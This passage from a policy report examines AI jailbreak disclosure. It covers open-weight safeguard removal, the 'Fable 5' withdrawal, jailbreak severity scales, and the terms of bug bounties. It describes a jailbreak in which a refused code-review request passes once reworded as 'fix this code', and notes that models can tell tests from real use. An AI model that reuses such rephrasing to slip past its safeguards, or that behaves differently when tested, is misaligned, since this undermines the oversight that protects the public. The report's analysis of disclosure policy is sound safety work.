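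Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access could reduce safety. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. If governments restrict open-weight models without providing a supervised alternative, he expects people elsewhere to turn to unofficial channels or providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. As evidence, he cites a US case over at least $160 million worth of smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

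These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good. Chip smugglers may still get fewer chips than they wanted. 10a Labs, whose evidence bears more directly on model weights, found that Chinese models made up 1% of the base models for new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. It attributes the change to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. If American developers stopped publishing weights, people who wanted an uncensored model would probably use whichever capable one was still available. One country's restrictions would then achieve little unless its models were well ahead of the rest.

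The removal tool's author defends access on political grounds, telling NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". This concern about who controls AI is serious, but it doesn't address the harm a stripped model could do to people who never chose to use it. *Guardrails Under Test* takes a middle position. It calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field, but urges developers to test before release whether their safeguards can survive removal attempts.

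Tse and colleagues recommend judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A small model of ordinary ability adds little by this measure, even if someone removes its safeguards the same day, but a model more capable than anything available could add a great deal. They also warn that small increases can add up, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

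### Testing and staged release

Since a developer cannot withdraw published weights, it has to look for serious flaws before releasing them. It has to test more than the model as released. Tse and colleagues advise developers to simulate attacks on their own weights and measure what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025, adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other models. Such a test may still miss some abilities, partly because an outsider may later find a better way to draw them out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice.

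The framework sorts models into three zones according to the results. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if people remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. A developer can move a model into the red zone after publishing the weights, but can then only ask hosting sites and other companies to help limit the harm.

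Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can misuse them and the developer cannot intervene. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a single test, and it would also consider how well society could withstand the harm. This is sensible in principle, since the same model is less dangerous where defences are strong, but it gives a developer that wants to publish a lot of freedom in judging its own model.

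When a developer releases a model in stages, ordinary coordinated disclosure still works until the weights are published. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. While a model is only on the developer's servers, someone who finds a flaw can report it privately, and the developer can fix it for everyone or decide not to publish the weights.

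This period can be short. The Chinese company Moonshot began offering its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. AISI and CAISI evaluated the hosted version and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Testers can find jailbreaks in 11 days, as AISI has shown with other models. But retraining and retesting a model may take longer, so a staged release helps only if the developer is willing to postpone publishing the weights when testers find a serious flaw.

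### Filtering training data

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data, so that stripping the model's safeguards would expose little dangerous knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to add harmful abilities much better than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks.

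Other results are mixed. OpenAI researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, five of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering works better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents. Filtering may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, because defending a system takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

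A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied by a user. If the user provides a paper on a pathogen, the model may be able to explain it even though it never saw the subject in training. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the information is hard to find and the user doesn't know enough to look for it. Filtering also has to happen early, because a developer that discovers a gap in the filter after publication may have to train a new model, and the old one will still be available.

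### Warning hosts and protecting likely targets

After publication, a finder or developer can still ask other companies to act. A useful notice would include the name, version and hash of the affected weights, any known derivatives, and whether a replacement exists. A hosting site could then remove the model or put a warning on its page, and an inference provider could switch to the corrected version.

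A few accounts supply most copies of the models in these studies. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads he could track. 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Contacting a few dozen people could therefore reach most users of a backdoored model. Tracing the derivatives would be harder. 10a Labs identified the origin of the base model for about 94% of the repositories it studied, but only by model family, and a notice would often need to name the exact version.

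Repackagers have good reason to act on a backdoor, since it endangers their users, but not on a missing safeguard when its absence is why people want the model. Some businesses also want models without safeguards. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned an uncensored model from one of the best-known makers of such models, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions. Most inference providers may be more cautious. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

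Providers offer the most protection with the largest models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, because most people need a company to run them. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that this protection disappears if someone with enough hardware hosts a version without safeguards in a country that permits it.

When neither the weights nor the people using them are likely to change, the remaining option is to protect whatever the model could help someone attack. If a model stripped of its safeguards can find flaws in a particular program, the program's maintainers can fix them. If it can help someone design a dangerous virus, companies that make DNA to order can screen for the relevant sequences. An embargo doesn't repair the model, but it can give these maintainers or companies time to act. Its length should depend on how quickly they can do so, and the finder has to tell them as well as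 the developer. This works only when a few organisations can prevent the harm. A model that writes convincing scam messages could be used against almost anyone, and a finder can't privately warn all of them.

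## Judging severity: the Fable 5 shutdown and the scales proposed since

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft severity scale soon after the model returned, and CNAS and the bug-bounty company 0DIN have their own methods. All three help to rank jailbreaks, but none specifies how many days a developer has to fix one or when the finder should publish it.

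### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep the general public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

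Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, which is how coordinated disclosure normally begins. But on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

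The accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

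CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. It was also fast by the standards of software disclosure. Less than four days passed between the model's release and its withdrawal, while Anthropic gives other vendors seven days to fix a bug that attackers are already using.

### What each side said

Officials described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position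 was that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model without refusing to work on a fix.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known bugs that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if a jailbreak like this justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

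The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what Fable 5 had produced, while officials seem to have worried about what else the same technique might get from a model with Mythos's abilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats, since they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same bugs would not have mattered much.

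The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, although Sacks denied any connection.

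### What outsiders could check

Outsiders had very little information because Amazon's report was private. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read it at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known bugs and new code in which they had planted bugs. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

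Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so she was not a neutral appointment, but she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

When Anthropic later tested other models on the bugs described in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found them too. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the bugs, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the abilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

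This is good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers little. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the demonstration used code with bugs that weaker models can find, and so did not test whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find bugs that only Mythos can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Outsiders who knew the prompts could have tested this on harder code, but they had no access to Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July, and after that they would have been testing it with a new classifier.

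The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the bug-finding. In July, Anthropic published lists of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. They classify debugging and fixing known bugs as "benign", but "exploit development" as "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers should block even though security professionals do it every day. It is debatable whether a script that tests a patch counts as an exploit. If it does, the technique bypassed the safeguards and obtained something Anthropic meant to block, even though an attacker could have obtained it elsewhere.

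No comparable information is public about what the other five or more companies told officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks that weekend, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June. On 18 June, as Herrera and Nolan note, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but raised more false alarms.

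Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra false alarms suggest she was right about the harm to defenders. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were already that strong, it is even less clear how severe officials finally judged the jailbreak to be.

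Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by CyberScoop, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic drew a similar lesson and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Anthropic's severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It modelled the scale on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software bugs from 0 to 10. The CJS scale covers only hacking, so it cannot rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

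Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which answers are any good.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
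- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. One that succeeds on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples range from a public prompt that disables safeguards across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) to a database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

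The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak would normally score low, but it could justify a higher level if it revealed a single critical bug in widely used software. An assessor can also raise the level if the developer doesn't foresee a fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another one. The one-way rule makes sense when developers assess their own models because it stops them from lowering an inconvenient total, though they can still choose low scores for the individual axes.

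Capability gain matters most in practice because, under the shortcut, a technique's breadth and ease of use don't count if it scores zero on this axis. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would probably score zero. Officials who thought it might open up Mythos's abilities would have scored it higher. The scale would therefore have shown where the two sides disagreed, but it would not have resolved the dispute.

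### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell bug to show how time affects a score. Log4Shell, a severe bug in a widely used logging program, became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large capability gain. The same finding from a jailbroken model today scores CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the bug and the attacker gains nothing.

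This is consistent with the rule against lowering a score, because that rule applies within a single assessment and these are separate assessments on different dates. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall without anyone fixing it. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers no longer need the jailbreak, and its capability gain drops. The measure helps decide which report to handle first, but like marginal risk for open-weight releases, it can make each new danger look small.

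### The CNAS and 0DIN alternatives

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal also uses four axes but gives no numbers or formula. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the forbidden content is, "universality" is how many prompts and subjects the jailbreak works for, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce it. "Depth" is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent.

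Anthropic's scale does not score depth separately. But a jailbreak that keeps working through a long agent task, as AISI's did on Fable 5, could help an attacker a great deal even if it worked for only a few kinds of task. Such a jailbreak would score lower on the CJS scale because it is narrow, and its depth would not directly raise the score.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is a formula for ranking the jailbreaks that researchers submit for payment. It gives a score out of 10:

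Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three values are the shares of tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works. Fidelity is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95.

The formula can rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly on every vendor's models but only makes them reproduce a copyrighted novel. 0DIN sets the subject value to zero when a technique cannot be redirected to other subjects, so this jailbreak scores 7.0. Another that works perfectly on every forbidden subject, including nerve agents, but on only one of five vendors and one of 31 models, scores about 6.5. The formula gives higher scores to techniques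 that work across companies and doesn't account for whether the output is dangerous or easy to find elsewhere. It would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model, though it may be reasonable for a bounty programme seeking techniques that affect the whole industry.

| What the scale considers | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | Only its quality |
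| Range of uses | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, across subjects | Subjects, 30% of the score |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly, under diffusion | Not scored |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Number of companies affected | Not scored | Tested separately | Vendors and models, 40% of the score |
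| Result | Sum, which an assessor may raise | Overall judgement | Weighted score out of 10 |

Intigriti, another bug-bounty company, rejects a single formula for rating safety findings. It agrees on a severity table with each customer, based on the type of harm, who is affected and the customer's worst case. A bank could use its table to judge how much a jailbreak of its chatbot matters, but two customers could rate the same jailbreak differently, so this method wouldn't help a government and a developer agree on its severity.

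### Whether a score can set a deadline

A CJS score does not come with a deadline. Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, and says it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. That is far more severe than a public prompt that works across many hacking tasks, which also rates CJS-4, so the promise may not cover every critical jailbreak.

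The promise also takes effect only once Anthropic has confirmed the severity, and it includes no deadline for that confirmation or for completing a mitigation. For CJS-1 to CJS-3, Anthropic says only that the scale will help it "calibrate" its response.

Anthropic could set a number of days for each level, as it does for other companies' software bugs, but experience in software security gives reason for caution. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that many organisations used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to patch, although the basic score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the bug or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It cites research that found that choosing which bugs to patch by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Project Zero also rejects severity as a basis for its deadlines.

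Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because it considers ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which affect how soon an attack could happen. It still leaves out where people use the model. A jailbreak that might embarrass the owner of a customer-service chatbot could do far more damage through an agent that controls a company's servers.

Discoverability poses a different problem, because disclosure changes the score. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that a jailbreak scores 3 on each axis except discoverability. Anthropic gives a technique 0 for discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the total is 9. If the reporter publishes it, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 13, although the model and the technique are the same. A developer could cite the lower score to justify taking its time, and the higher one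 to argue that the finder should stay silent.

The zero for confidentiality also assumes that nobody else will find the technique. Amazon reported its jailbreak privately, but any programmer might type "fix this code". The jailbreak could score 0 because a trusted reporter kept it secret or full marks because it was so easy to find, and Anthropic doesn't say which rule takes priority. A finder could avoid both problems by giving two scores, one for how easily others could discover the technique today and one that assumes publication. The difference between them would show how much publishing would add to the danger. CNAS's diffusion axis would help because it distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt that anyone can paste in.

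### Who decides the score

For now, each developer judges the severity of flaws reported in its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that when FAR.AI reports a flaw, developers listen but contest its severity. Anthropic's draft gives no procedure for a finder who disagrees with a score. The independent appeals panel in the Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal could serve as a template.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise publication. The government would then choose a response based on the severity, such as a patch, identity checks for users or a complete shutdown. Under this process, officials would have had a comparison with weaker models before they acted against Fable 5, instead of getting one from Anthropic afterwards.

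CAISI might not have been neutral, though, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the export-control order, and its staff might find it hard to contradict their own leaders. The proposal would also take away finders' right to publish at any time, which they have under CERT/CC's rules. CNAS gives no time limit after which a finder could publish without the government's approval.

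Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale that AI developers maintain themselves, and suggests giving it to an established standards group. It prefers OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, called AIVSS. The writer is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so he is not neutral either, but its members also include people from NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. A group like this could maintain the rules, but somebody would still have to apply them to each report within hours or days.

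Anthropic already uses its scale's terms in its safety report on Fable 5.1. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for the whole industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A common scale would make it easier to compare reports from different companies, but the companies whose models it rates would own the Forum's scale.

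## Who a researcher can tell, and what may be published

A developer can't rate or fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and many AI companies give outsiders no way to report one. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, but researchers must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which may stop them from warning other companies whose models have the same flaw. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also accepted reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with hacking, without requiring an NDA.

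### What 264 companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose AI products were listed by Gartner, a market-research firm. They looked for each company's policy on bug bounty platforms, on the web and in the standard website file that lists contacts for reporting bugs, then checked the company's own site.

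They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make their own models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel. The overall figures therefore overstate the difficulty of reporting a jailbreak of a well-known model, but not of a product built on one.

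Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

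The counts are small (the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from only 11 mentions), but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept flaws that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property, and tend to exclude those that mainly harm other people.

The study sorts the companies into three profiles. It calls 46 "proactive" because they state which AI reports they want or offer another way to submit them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, publish detailed rules for AI flaws, while eight, including OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. A proactive company may still reject jailbreak reports, as Google and Meta do. The 115 "silent" companies accept security reports but don't mention AI. Some of them fix AI flaws anyway, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection that let an attacker run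 code. The 103 "restrictive" companies are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

Policies changed slowly at first. The earliest change the study found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 by August, when the data end. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened new programmes since then.

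### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives a later maximum of $35,000. Only people Anthropic has invited or accepted can take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's rule that participants may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without consent.

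OpenAI's biological bounty has similar terms. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) took applications for only three weeks. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, starting with GPT-5.6. Applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign an NDA. The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". To win the full reward, a finder needed one prompt that got the model to answer five dangerous questions without setting off its moderation system.

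The reward is large for a jailbreak, but security flaws can earn much more. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in its ordinary security programme, more than three times the jailbreak reward.

Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Quartz (2026) reported the plan around 1 July, when the model returned. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak without signing an NDA, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Finders may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, so depending on the jailbreak's subject, a finder has to choose between this programme and a paid one with strict secrecy.

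The table compares these terms with the two companies' rules for ordinary security bugs.

| Programme | Who may report | Publication | Telling other companies | Promised first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons jailbreaks | People it invites or accepts | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear | "Timely feedback" |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | After agreeing the timing | Allowed | Not given |
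| Anthropic, ordinary security bugs | HackerOne users not under US sanctions | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar bugs in their products | 3 business days |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Applicants it accepts | NDA covers all findings | Unclear | Not given |
| OpenAI, ordinary security bugs | Any outside finder | On an agreed date after a fix | Not given | 3 business days, as a target |

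OpenAI and Anthropic both let finders publish ordinary bugs eventually. OpenAI asks finders to stay silent while it works on a fix, then agrees on a publication date with them. In its May 2026 policy on the bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic "fully" supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even a bug's existence until it confirms in writing. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although Anthropic has targets of 30 and 45 days for publishing the bugs it finds in other people's software.

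### Jailbreaks outside the bounties

A person who can't or won't join a private bounty has fewer options. Anthropic's HackerOne policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, and its Transparency Hub lists a different one. In the policy, Anthropic promises a reply within three business days and protection from legal action, but doesn't make clear whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that to get attention for their findings, they have had to contact people they knew on the right teams, which is not an option for most researchers.

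In 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks could reveal information about biological threats. This is useful because the person who notices a dangerous post may not be a jailbreaker. These reports need no NDA to keep the technique secret, since it is already public.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty, mainly for flaws that let someone hijack an AI agent or bypass account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may consider a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that helps with weapons could easily meet the first condition but not the second, because fixing it may require retraining a classifier and testing many variants. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*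 found that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, with an average payment of $250 over the latest three months. The essay considers strong safeguards the most likely explanation, but narrow rules and a lack of publicity could also explain these low figures.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws such as a hijacked assistant that leaks a user's emails. It directs people to report harmful answers through feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these in 2026, they could give an answer a thumbs-down or report it as illegal. Neither form had a place to describe the jailbreak method, and Google didn't promise to act on either. SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it.

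### When several companies have the same flaw

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from companies A, B and C, and the finder reports it only to A. If A fixes it and then publishes the technique, or lets the finder do so, attackers can use it on B's and C's models. Even without publication, anyone already using the technique will notice that it has stopped working on A's model and may try it elsewhere. Attackers can't, however, study the fix by comparing two versions of the classifier, as they can with a program, because the classifier runs on A's servers.

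If the finder has signed A's NDA, A can keep the technique from becoming public, but B and C may not hear of it either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the finder's right to warn them legally ambiguous. The safest course is to ask A for written permission, but then a competitor of B and C decides whether they are warned. A finder who intends to warn several companies should therefore warn them before joining a private programme, even if they lose the bounty.

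This problem is probably common, since the Inception jailbreak worked on eight companies' services. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then used unchanged on leading ones.

Under Anthropic's rules for ordinary bugs, a finder may not tell a third party about a bug in Anthropic's systems until Anthropic agrees, but may report similar bugs to the companies that have them. The finder could therefore warn another company by testing the technique on that company's model and sending it those results, without mentioning Anthropic. Adding the same clause to the weapons bounties would remove most of the ambiguity about such warnings.

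Anthropic at first required companies using Mythos in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, to keep what they learned inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and others, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Those findings concerned other people's software, so this was a smaller concession than letting people describe failures they find in Anthropic's own safeguards.

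A finder may not know which company to tell. Many products run on another company's model, which the product's seller can't repair. Piao and colleagues recommend that such sellers either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer so that finders can contact it themselves.

### Why companies restrict reports

The best argument for secrecy is that the reports can be dangerous. Proof that a jailbreak works may include accurate instructions for making a weapon, and the prompt may work for anyone until the developer fixes the vulnerability. Vetting finders and restricting what they publish reduce this risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the argument but think current NDAs go further than it justifies, because they still apply after a fix and cover findings that contain nothing dangerous.

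Companies also worry about the number of reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI have warned that sorting them could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. For a weapons jailbreak, a specialist may have to judge whether the answers are correct. Anthropic kept its 2025 bounty invitation-only so it could give participants timely feedback. For ordinary bugs, it requires working proof and may close AI-written or scanner-generated reports that are false or theoretical. Similar rules could keep an open jailbreak programme manageable.

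Some claims are wrong or impossible for outsiders to check. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* could treat as established only that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and that Anthropic disputed it. False claims are a reason to demand evidence and to have a private channel for it, because without one a finder may have to post the evidence publicly to be believed.

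Other companies doubt that jailbreaks belong in a bounty. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies excluded certain AI flaws because they had no demonstrable security impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problem was hard to reproduce. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing every one may be "completely infeasible". The session argument makes sense for a bug that steals another user's data, but a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could harm people outside the session. Google is probably right that it can't prevent every jailbreak, but reports are still useful because a developer can block a technique it knows about, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. Google's objection is a better argument against promising a complete fix by a fixed date than against accepting reports.

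Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less flattering motive, the fear that a written report could later help someone sue the company for negligence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. This shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

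They also argue that Anthropic opened its hacking programme because of the Fable 5 shutdown, not because hacking jailbreaks are the greater danger. The timing supports this, but there is also a practical reason to treat hacking and biology differently. If a jailbreak reveals a software bug, the software's maker can patch it, but nobody can immunise people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. This justifies more care with prompts and answers about biology, but not a ban on telling another developer about them.

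Too much secrecy can also drive finders away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, complained that people who joined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. A rejected finder would get no money and no right to publish. Some finders may post their jailbreaks publicly instead. Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid channels could lead a malicious finder to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

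### Proposals for better channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose reforms in two stages. Developers would start by accepting reports about both weapons and hacking all year, and publishing the standards they use to judge those reports. Their NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. But finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, whichever came first, and could warn governments and other affected developers. An independent expert would hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened.

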